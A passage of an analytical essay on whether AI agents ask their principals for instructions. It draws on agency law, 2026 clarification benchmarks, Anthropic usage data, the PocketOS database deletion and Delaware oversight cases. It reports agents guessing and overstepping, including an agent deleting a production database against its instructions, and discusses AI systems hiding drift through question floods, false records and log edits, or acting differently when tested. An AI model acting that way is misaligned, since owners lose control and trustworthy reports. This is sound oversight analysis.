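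Even the firm that deploys the system may not see its questions. According to Askell and colleagues, operators often don't follow conversations as they happen, and some run Claude in automated processes with no human user. A question Claude asks there may reach nobody. The wholesaler has to provide somewhere to send questions, such as an inbox someone reads or a phone number someone answers.

That person must also be able to answer before the decision is due. A credit manager who replies by the afternoon can answer in time about an order that ships tomorrow, but not about a payment that leaves in thirty seconds. For each kind of decision, the owners should therefore name a person, a deputy, and a time after which the question goes to the deputy.

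Gaps in these arrangements can put the wholesaler in breach toward its customers. Suppose it requires an employee to approve every message to a customer. The AI system reads the insolvency notice at eight and a minute later submits a good question to the producer for approval. The employee is on vacation and has no deputy, so the question isn't sent before the retailer's offer lapses that evening, and the producer finds out a week later. The wholesaler has failed to ask the producer for instructions, even though its AI system tried to.

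## How often AI agents ask: tests and records of use

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether AI agents ask for instructions, mostly by removing something from a task and recording whether the agent asked about it, guessed or stopped. Results varied widely between models, but in most tests the agents guessed more often than they asked. When researchers varied how much damage a mistake could do, the agents' behavior barely changed.

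### Tasks with hidden gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 300 tasks that AI agents could already do and removed things the agents needed to know. In half the tasks the agent changes real software, and in the other half it writes a database query to answer a question. Each task has about four gaps. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are requests with several possible meanings, and 22% are contradictions. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop has to be.

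An agent can't find most of these gaps just by reading the request. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The olive oil case is similar, since the producer's instructions looked complete until the buyer failed.

The agent can question a simulated person, played by another AI model that has the answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The agent needs every answer to complete the task correctly.

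Trinh and colleagues score the asking itself with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that target a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that covers four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

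In the results below, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
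| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The fall in the share of tasks solved, from 67–91% to 1–39%, overstates how rarely the agents asked, because some of it comes from the design of the test. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap will ask about all four in only about 14% of its attempts. The simulated person also rejected about one relevant question in eleven. Recall, which ranged from 14% to 61%, is a better measure of how often the agents asked.

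The models failed in different ways. The two OpenAI models asked only one or two questions per task and mostly worked from false assumptions without noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more problems but did not always ask about them. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 of its failures on the database tasks, all cases where it had pursued the wrong goal or submitted work it had reason to think was bad. In 8 of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked. In law, an agent with such evidence has notice of the problem and a poor excuse for continuing.

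GPT-5.5 asked about 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, up from 25% for GPT-5.4, and solved 29% of the tasks, up from 9%. Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved on Opus 4.6, asking about 50% of the gaps compared with 49%.

### Coding agents that guess

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on tasks where a wrong guess can destroy something, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action and identify its object, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system and be impossible to undo.

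Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. The agents asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. In 27% to 46% of runs, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 56% to 68%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

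Agents did worst when they couldn't tell which object the user meant. When the instruction named the object exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. When the instruction was as vague as "the old one" and several objects fitted, that rate fell to 9%. Agents asked more often as the object became less clear, but many picked a plausible candidate and went ahead.

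The agents hardly reacted to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would be widespread and permanent. Under the asking rule, an agent should be more ready to ask when the possible loss is larger. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the object is unclear, such as which file to delete, but not when the action is merely dangerous. That is plausible, though the agents learned about the stakes only from the wording of the instructions, and a more vivid warning might have had more effect.

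The harness, the software around the model, also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% inside another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to put a question to the user. If so, the wholesaler's owners would partly decide how often their AI system consults them when they choose its harness, probably without realizing it.

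These results come from fairly small models run with confirmation prompts turned off. A firm that kept the prompts on and had someone read them would catch some of the mistakes. The rates of asking also include a few instructions that needed no clarification, since one version in sixteen fully stated both the action and the object.

### Rules the agents never heard

Instructions can also leave out what the agent must not do. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version states everything. In the other six, the goal, the background information or the rules are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

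When everything was stated, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and followed its rules in 98.7%. When the rules were missing, agents finished in 77.5% of runs but followed the rules in only 4.7%. They asked for information or permission in 4.9% of those runs.

The agents broke rules that Huang and colleagues had removed from their instructions, so the violations don't necessarily show recklessness. One task is to write a report from a website's access logs. The full version labels two of the available items as private or secret, while a version with ambiguous rules presents them as useful for checking the report. An agent that opens them in the second version does something its user didn't want, but it has little reason to suspect this. A human agent without notice of a problem has no duty to ask about it, and it would be odd to expect more of software.

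When the rules were missing, none of the 2,880 runs both finished the task and followed them. This held across all 20 combinations, which suggests that the missing rules mostly forbade things any agent would naturally do.

The agents may be partly to blame, since one of the private items in the log task was called a "security-debug packet", a name that might have made a careful clerk hesitate. The results don't separate agents that had no warning from agents that missed one. They are better evidence that principals should write down their prohibitions than that agents won't ask about unwritten ones.

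A missing goal is much easier to notice, and the agents asked in 31.8% of the runs that lacked one. In one such run, an agent was told to set permissions on a shared folder, but not which ones. It read the policy, asked for "the desired permission configuration and required final action", and changed nothing, much as a good human assistant would have done.

Other agents in the same position left the work undone without asking. Huang and colleagues counted 112 runs with a missing goal in which one combination of model and harness broke no rules but didn't finish. The agent asked a question in 55 of these runs and none in the other 57. It may have run out of time in some of those 57, since each run had a five-minute limit.

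Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They assumed that an agent that asked would then have done as well as it did with full information. On that assumption, answers would raise the share of runs that finished properly and within the rules from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing. The second gain is small because agents that don't realize they need to ask can't benefit from answers.

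### Telling agents that questions are costly

The agents discussed so far had no information about how busy their users were. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 versions, and let agents question a simulated user. They also tested the effect of telling the agent that the user's time is precious.

The differences between models were again large. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of runs on one benchmark and in none on another. Answers often helped. On 100 tasks involving various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% when it couldn't ask and 78% when it could.

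Pu and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tool-use tasks 300 times for each of four descriptions of the user. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much further the agent got through its tasks than when it could not ask.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, and to be interrupted only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
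| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting in a live session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

An agent told that the user was very busy asked a third fewer questions than one told nothing, and lost more than a quarter of the benefit of asking. An agent told that the user was waiting asked 80 more questions than one told nothing, but gained only 2.3 points. The extra questions evidently helped much less than those the agent asked however the user was described.

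The agent was also fairly sensible about which questions to drop. It asked roughly one question per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, and about one every five runs when agents could work the information out and the user was busy. This was one model on one set of tasks, but it responded to how much a question would burden the user much as the asking rule recommends.

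Principals should therefore be careful with instructions like "Don't bother me unless you have to." If the wholesaler's owners give their system that instruction and it then asks them very little, the reason may be more the instruction than that the system was rarely unsure.

### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train models to ask at better moments. Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B on 120 of their tasks for each of the two kinds of work. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about.

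On 30 unseen tasks of each kind, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on databases also got better at asking about software, and vice versa. This suggests the models learned something general about recognizing gaps, instead of memorizing which details are often missing from one kind of request. But 30 tasks is a small test, and the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured.

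Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a smaller model to answer questions about financial tables and other texts. A user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. The training rewarded the model for asking about an ambiguous request, and penalized it for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. A further reward depended on how much the user's reply helped a fixed model predict the correct answer, so vague questions received little of it.

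Before this stage of training, the model never asked for clarification. Afterward, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Instructions alone had worked badly. An untrained model of the same size, told to choose between asking and answering, asked more often about the clear requests (41%) than the ambiguous ones (33%).

The trained model asked questions on 26% of clear requests, and only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, about three in five of the model's questions were unnecessary. Most of what a wholesaler's AI system does is presumably routine, so a system like this would take up much of its owners' attention with things they had already settled.

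Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, used a method closer to the asking rule. They stopped the agent partway through a task and ran the rest several times from the same point. In some runs the agent first asked a particular question, and in others it carried on as it normally would. The difference in average results measures the question's value to that agent. Even an informative question has no value if the agent would have done equally well without the answer. For example, asking a traveler which airline they prefer doesn't help if both available flights are with the same airline.

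The value of asking a question also changes as an agent learns, so CLEAT keeps measuring that value during training. The trained agent, a small model with four billion parameters, correctly judged whether a request needed a question 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the best rival method and 66% for the same model untrained. It did less well at the work that followed asking, completing 35% of a set of airline customer service tasks.

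All three projects used simulated users, who answer at once and never get tired. CLEAT would be especially hard to use with real people, because it repeats the same conversation with a user who must want the same thing each time and remember nothing of the earlier ones. The training results show that a language model's tendency to guess can be changed, but not how a trained model would treat a manager who has already answered 80 questions that day.

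### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes real use, mostly of Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. Claude Code was asking for a decision when it offered the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or sought approval before acting (11%). It also asked for test results or similar information (21%) and for passwords or access (12%), which the user could supply without deciding much. Another 13% of stops were about vague or incomplete requests.

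Claude Code does consult people, and for reasons that agency law would recognize. The study can't show whether it consults them often enough, because Anthropic counted the questions Claude asked but not the ones it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Asking more questions on complex tasks isn't clear evidence that Claude knows when it is unsure, because those tasks also contain more to be unsure about. A model that overlooked the same share of gaps in its instructions on every task would still ask more on complex ones.

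Other figures suggest less human involvement. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

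Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these judgments too, with limited information about what the customers' systems were doing, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

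### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database, the live data its customers depended on, in April 2026. The company was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the loss to April 24, though some reports say April 25.

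The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credentials problem, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this single command also destroyed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

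Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction, because the user meant the agent to work only on the staging environment and the instruction didn't enforce this. But the agent's instructions also prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the rule prohibited the deletion even if the agent believed that the volume belonged to the staging environment.

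PocketOS had therefore given a sensible standing instruction, and the agent disobeyed it. In the Restatement's terms, this is a breach of the duty to follow instructions more than a failure to ask about a gap. It is arguably more worrying for a principal, because principals usually fix a gap by writing a rule.

Limits outside the agent would have been more reliable. The agent had access to a credential that could delete the volume, and Railway's system carried out the command at once. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and introduced new safeguards, including wider use of a 48-hour delay before deletions take effect. A wrong deletion does much less harm with such a delay, because someone has two days to notice and reverse it.

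Much of this account comes from the founder of PocketOS, who had to answer to customers and so had an incentive to blame suppliers. A single case also can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that a capable model can skip an obvious question in ordinary work, outside any test designed to provoke that mistake.

### Businesses with nobody to ask

PocketOS was a human-run company that used an AI agent for one job. When an AI system runs a whole business, the owners may have decided in advance not to be consulted. Andon Labs largely made that choice when it gave its AI agent Luna broad discretion over the shop in San Francisco.

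If an agent running a business like this rarely asked questions, that would mostly reflect the owners' choice to leave decisions to it. A fair test of whether Luna asks when it should must look at decisions that Andon Labs hadn't left to it, such as taking out a large loan.

### Newer models and suspected tests

Most of the tests used models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Study | Models tested |
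|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 |
| Trinh and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, with later additions including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Ji and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek-v4 |
| Huang and colleagues, October 2026 | Two DeepSeek V4 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GLM-5.3 |

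None of them includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and there is some reason to think it behaves better. OpenAI tested whether its models exceed their permissions when a task is very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AM-Bench, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But an agent can stay within its permissions by quietly giving up, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra asks more.

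Another problem with all the test results is that a model may suspect it is being tested. The tasks contain many clues, such as an oddly convenient gap in the request or a user who answers every question about anything else with the same two words. A model that developers have trained to ask in such situations may ask in the test and still guess in a real warehouse, where the gaps look different. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as a student who checks every answer in an exam may be careless at work.

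A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also make its results too unfavorable. A model that treats a server as imaginary may delete things on it more readily than it would on a real one. Because the error can go either way, suspicion makes test results a less certain guide to what the same model will do at work.

Researchers can check the reasoning that many models write out before acting for signs that the model suspects a test, but this check is becoming less reliable. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down, researchers reading its reasoning won't know to discount the result.

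A firm can avoid part of the problem by using its own records. The wholesaler's owners could pick a few hundred past decisions that their instructions didn't cover, have someone judge which ones deserved a question, and count how many of those the AI system asked about. The system would have made those decisions during its ordinary work, so it would have had no reason to suspect a test. If it asked in 60% of such cases in trials before the owners switched it on, and in 20% since, the owners should trust the second figure.

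## Whether failure to ask shows that an AI-run organization has drifted

Suppose the olive oil wholesaler's owners have never said whether it may supply a rival wholesaler. They discover that three months ago their AI systems signed a one-year contract to do so without asking anyone. The business may no longer be doing what the owners want, as one of them concludes, but the systems' failure to ask is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

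### The argument in five premises

The owner's argument goes like this:

1. A situation arose that the owners' instructions did not address.
2. The organization had notice of it.
3. The organization had a duty to ask the owners.
4. It did not ask them.
5. A faithful organization, meaning one that still does what its owners direct or would direct, would have asked.

The owner concludes that the organization has drifted.

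Several of these premises could easily be false. Two years ago the owners may have told the systems to sell to anyone who pays on time, which arguably covers rivals. They may have left the choice of customers to the systems, so the systems had nothing to ask. Or the systems may have sent a question to an inbox that nobody reads, so the owners can't conclude that the systems never asked just because they can't find a question.

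Notice is more complicated for an organization than for a single agent. Suppose one AI system read that the customer belonged to the rival, and another signed the contract without seeing this. A court might well decide that the wholesaler had notice, but the system that signed had no reason to ask. Its failure to ask is hardly evidence that it has stopped following the owners' wishes, even if the wholesaler is liable as a result.

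Most of the difficulty is in the fifth premise, that a faithful organization would have asked. Failure to ask proves that an organization is unfaithful only if a faithful one would *certainly* have asked, and no organization asks every question it should. If a faithful organization would only *probably* have asked, the conclusion is only probable too, and may not be very probable.

Drift must also last, and one contract is a single event. The owners would have a much simpler case if they had told the systems to bring them every contract above $50,000 and the systems had ignored that instruction for months. The departure would be lasting, and the owners wouldn't need to infer anything from the silence because they had given a direction.

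### What one missed question is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can put a number on the fifth premise:

P(drift | silence) = P(silence | drift) × P(drift) / P(silence)

The left side is the probability that an organization has drifted, given that it skipped a required question. On the right, P(drift) is the probability of drift before anyone knew about the skipped question, and P(silence) is the chance that an organization skips one, whether or not it has drifted.

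Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-run organizations (5%) have drifted, and that drifted organizations skip a required question 60% of the time and faithful ones 30% of the time. If each organization faces one such question, 30 drifted organizations and 285 faithful ones skip it. Only 30 of the 315 that skip it have drifted, so a skipped question raises the probability that an organization has drifted from 5% to about 10%.

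If faithful organizations instead skip only 2% of required questions, 19 of them are silent, along with the same 30 drifted ones, and the probability that a silent organization has drifted is about 61%. Silence is stronger evidence of drift in this case only because faithful organizations are so rarely silent.

The table shows how the result depends on the starting probability and on how often faithful organizations skip required questions. The skip rate for drifted organizations is 60% throughout.

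| Faithful organizations skip | Probability of drift, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 24% | 60% |
| 2% | 61% | 88% |

The 5% is an assumption. Owners who already have reason for concern, perhaps because customers have complained, should start from a higher figure. The 30% may be too low for current AI systems, since every agent that Trinh and colleagues tested missed a larger share. If faithful organizations skip questions as often as drifted ones do, a missing question is no evidence of drift. A missing question should become stronger evidence as AI systems get better at asking.

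Repeated failures to ask may be no stronger evidence of drift than a single failure if they all have the same cause. If each failure were independent of the others, five in a row would raise the probability of drift from 5% to 63%, even though faithful organizations skip 30% of questions. But suppose the 30% rate arises because three in ten faithful organizations run on software with no working way to reach the owners, while the rest always ask. Suppose also that six in ten drifted organizations never ask and the other four always do. Then the first missed question raises the probability to 10%, and further missed questions don't change it.

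### Innocent reasons for silence

The most common innocent explanation is probably incompetence. The systems may not have noticed the gap in the owners' instructions, or may have noticed it and guessed anyway, as many AI agents do in tests. The owners should still fix this fault, but a system that guesses badly about everything hasn't turned away from its owners' wishes in particular.

Fewer questions can also be a sign of success, because the systems may have learned how the owners would answer. If the owners approved sales to two other competitors last year, the systems could reasonably infer that the owners would approve a sale to a third.

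Sometimes the owners are responsible for the systems' failure to ask. The agent that Pu and colleagues tested asked less when they described its user as very busy, and owners who complain about interruptions may unintentionally have the same effect. Owners who rarely reply also make asking less useful. If they answer only one question in five, a question has at most a 20% chance of preventing a mistake, and the systems may sensibly ask only about the largest decisions.

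Finally, the owners may be overloaded. If they have time for only 100 questions about 10,000 unaddressed situations, the systems will not ask about 99% of them even in a perfectly faithful organization. The duty to ask may not apply in many of those situations, because consulting the owners isn't feasible.

Drift itself need not involve any wish to deceive. Suppose the wholesaler's developers keep adjusting the AI systems to increase sales. A question can delay a sale or lead the owners to forbid it, so the adjustments may gradually produce systems that ask less whenever the owners might object. The owners could look for differences like these:

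| Explanation | What the owners should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Incompetence | Missed questions of every kind, including many where the owners would have agreed |
| Learned answers | Decisions that match the owners' earlier answers |
| Unanswered or unwelcome questions | A fall in questions after the owners ignored some or complained |
| Overload | The systems still ask the most valuable questions and drop the rest |
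| Drift | Missed questions concentrated where the owners would have said no |

These explanations can be true together. An organization whose owners never reply may begin by guessing because it has to, and later drift because nobody corrects its mistakes.

To check for the pattern in the last row, the owners need to know what they would have said if asked. Someone could describe 50 past decisions to them without revealing what the systems did. The owners would write down their own answers, then compare them with what the systems did. They need to answer first because people who already know that a contract exists may talk themselves into approving it. This comparison tests for drift more directly than counting questions does.

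### The General Motors ignition switch

Employees of human companies can fail to tell the board about serious problems for years without anyone intending to defy it. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, in which a light bump to the key could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. According to Vice Chancellor Glasscock's opinion in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015), the board did not hear about the defect until February 2014.

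The board then hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a US Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses. GM's engineers had known from the start that the cars could stall while moving but did not consider this a safety issue. The engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail too, so committees debated whether a repair was worth its cost.

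GM had designed one of those committees to catch this kind of mistake. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that the committee brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they would recognize when a problem in one part affected another. The engineers who raised the question had asked the right experts but still did not get the right answer.

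By 2007, people outside GM had connected the switch to the airbag failures. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's files that year included an electronic copy of one crash investigator's findings, but that no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the later years. Valukas found that by 2011 GM's staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and that the switch might be to blame, and that outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. The staff still showed no urgency. GM's own explanation, quoted in Consumer Reports (2014), was "a pattern of incompetence and neglect". Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014) says the workers were dismissed for misconduct or failure to act. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling'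 Report*, chief executive Mary Barra said the inquiry had revealed no conspiracy to cover up the facts.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this, telling Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defense against criminal charges. It accused him of leaving out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If so, some of the silence was less innocent than GM suggested. GM had also hired Valukas, so outsiders had some reason to be cautious about his conclusions.

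Even so, someone who concluded in 2005 that people were disloyal because the board didn't know about the problem would probably have been wrong about most of those involved. The engineers thought the problem was an inconvenience, so they didn't tell the board. An AI-run organization could easily fail to report a serious problem in a similar way if one system classified it as minor and every later system relied on that label.

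Neglect is harder to classify. An organization that knows about a danger for three years and does little about it has drifted, even though nobody chose this, because it has departed from what its board would direct and the departure has lasted. But the evidence of drift is the three years of inaction, while the failure to tell the board mainly explains why nobody ended the inaction.

### What Delaware courts infer from silence

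American judges have had to decide what they may infer when important news never reaches a company's board. Many of these cases come from Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue on its behalf when directors fail to oversee it, in what lawyers call a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring warnings, which judges call red flags.

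In 2014, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. According to a shareholder's complaint, managers knew about the problem, but the minutes of that year's board meetings don't mention it. In September the directors heard that a recent sanitation audit "went well". Listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people, and in April 2015 the company recalled everything it sold.

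Chief Justice Strine (2019) allowed the shareholder's claim to continue in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company made almost nothing but ice cream, so these gaps supported an inference that the directors had not made a good-faith effort to oversee food safety.

The court treated the managers' silence as evidence about the directors rather than the managers. (It also revived a claim against two managers, but that was because too many directors had close ties to the chief executive to decide impartially whether to sue.) By analogy, if the wholesaler's owners gave their AI systems no way to ask questions and never made clear that they expected any, the systems' silence is stronger evidence about the owners than about the systems.

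GM's shareholders lost on this point. GM's directors were as uninformed as Blue Bell's, but the company had a risk committee and, from 2010, a chief risk officer. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015) reports Glasscock's conclusion that the shareholders hadn't shown red flags "that the board consciously ignored". The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016) affirmed his decision for the reasons he gave. Strine later described the shareholders as complaining that the reporting system should have been better, which isn't enough.

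*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) is closer to the question about AI systems, because the court considered what to infer about someone who should have reported to the board. David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. In October 2016, more than a dozen workers complained to a federal agency about sexual harassment, and workers in over thirty cities walked out. Further complaints and a strike in ten cities followed in 2018. Vice Chancellor Laster held that corporate officers must either deal with such red flags or report them upward.

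Laster presumed that Fairhurst had acted in good faith, then gave three reasons for inferring the opposite. First, Fairhurst had himself committed several acts of harassment, according to the complaint. Second, his department had ignored employees' complaints. Last, the company's records contained no evidence that Fairhurst had reported the problem to the directors before June 2019. His apparent silence therefore added to an inference that other facts already supported considerably.

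For the period from 2019, Laster could no longer infer that Fairhurst was consciously ignoring the problem, because Fairhurst was then helping management respond and reporting to a board committee. But Laster thought Fairhurst might not have been making a sincere effort. An officer's loyalty therefore can't be judged solely by whether he reports.

Nobody won damages from Fairhurst in this suit. Laster (2023), in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him and could not show that asking would have been futile. The court also dismissed the claims against the directors because, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains, they needed only to make a good-faith effort to respond.

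The rulings for the shareholders came before any trial. At that stage, a Delaware court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favor. An inference can be reasonable without being more likely than not. *Marchand* and *McDonald's* therefore support investigating silence, but they don't show that silence usually means disloyalty.

### Asking that hides drift

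An organization can also ask many questions and still keep its owners from deciding anything important. In the example with a 30% skip rate, seeing the organization ask a required question lowers the probability of drift from 5% to about 3%, assuming the question gave the owners a real chance to decide.

Suppose the AI systems send the owners 400 questions a day, mostly about pallet wrap and delivery times, and the question about supplying the rival is number 380. The owners will probably approve it without much thought, if they read it at all, and the organization can then show that it asked. Sending too many questions is weak evidence of drift by itself, because badly trained systems also ask about things their owners have already settled. The evidence is stronger if important questions regularly arrive late in the day or in the middle of large batches.

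A subtler possibility is that the systems ask only when they already know the answer. They might ask whether to renew a contract with a supplier the owners like, but sign a contract with that supplier's rival without asking. The owners would regularly receive sensible requests and approve nearly all of them. But questions whose answers the systems can predict prevent no mistakes, so answering them would waste the owners' time. Blue Bell's directors were in a similar position when they heard about the good audit but not the positive listeria tests.

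The owners could check for this by having the systems record the answer they expect before asking each question. Suppose the predictions turn out right 99% of the time, but the owners disagree with a quarter of a random sample of decisions the systems never asked about. The systems are asking about the wrong decisions. This would show the owners that they can't take reassurance from a high approval rate, but it wouldn't prove drift, since a system that overestimates its own accuracy would produce much the same result.

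Questions can also circulate among AI systems without reaching a human. The sales system asks an AI manager, which asks an AI legal reviewer, and all three record that they escalated the matter. GM's staff had names for two similar habits. Glasscock's opinion describes the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

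Owners should count only the questions that reached someone with authority over the decision, early and clearly enough to affect it. If an AI manager often settles questions that the owners haven't delegated to it, they should be as worried as if no one had asked, even when the log shows many escalations.

### Patterns that are better evidence

Some patterns are stronger evidence of drift than a missing question because they rarely occur in organizations that haven't drifted. The percentages below are illustrative guesses, and the last column again assumes a 5% initial probability of drift.

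| What the owners find | Faithful organizations that show it | Drifted organizations that show it | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skipped question | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| A fall in questions without new standing instructions | 15% | 45% | 14% |
| Silence that grows with the stakes | 5% | 40% | 30% |
| Concealment afterward | 1% | 20% | 51% |

Suppose the systems asked the owners 60 questions a week in March and 20 in September, while unaddressed situations stayed at about 200 a week. The owners would expect this fall if they had issued standing instructions in the meantime. If they hadn't, the systems may have learned from earlier answers, in which case their recent decisions should match those answers. A software update may also be responsible, since the harness around a model affects how often it asks. A fall that begins on the day of an update probably has a technical cause,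 though the update could also have caused drift.

If the wholesaler's systems ask about 80% of unaddressed decisions worth less than $1,000 but only 30% of those worth more than $50,000, neither overload nor ordinary incompetence explains the difference well. Overloaded systems should drop small questions first, and incompetent ones may ignore the stakes altogether, as the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests nearly did. The owners should still compare decisions with similar deadlines, because large deals may leave less time to ask.

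Concealment is probably the best evidence of drift, because a system that never noticed a gap in its instructions has nothing to hide. An omission alone doesn't show concealment, since a system that overlooked the question of supplying rivals won't mention it in its weekly report either. The system is concealing the sale if it enters the rival under a false name, gives the owners a false reason for the sale, or changes the log after they start asking about it.

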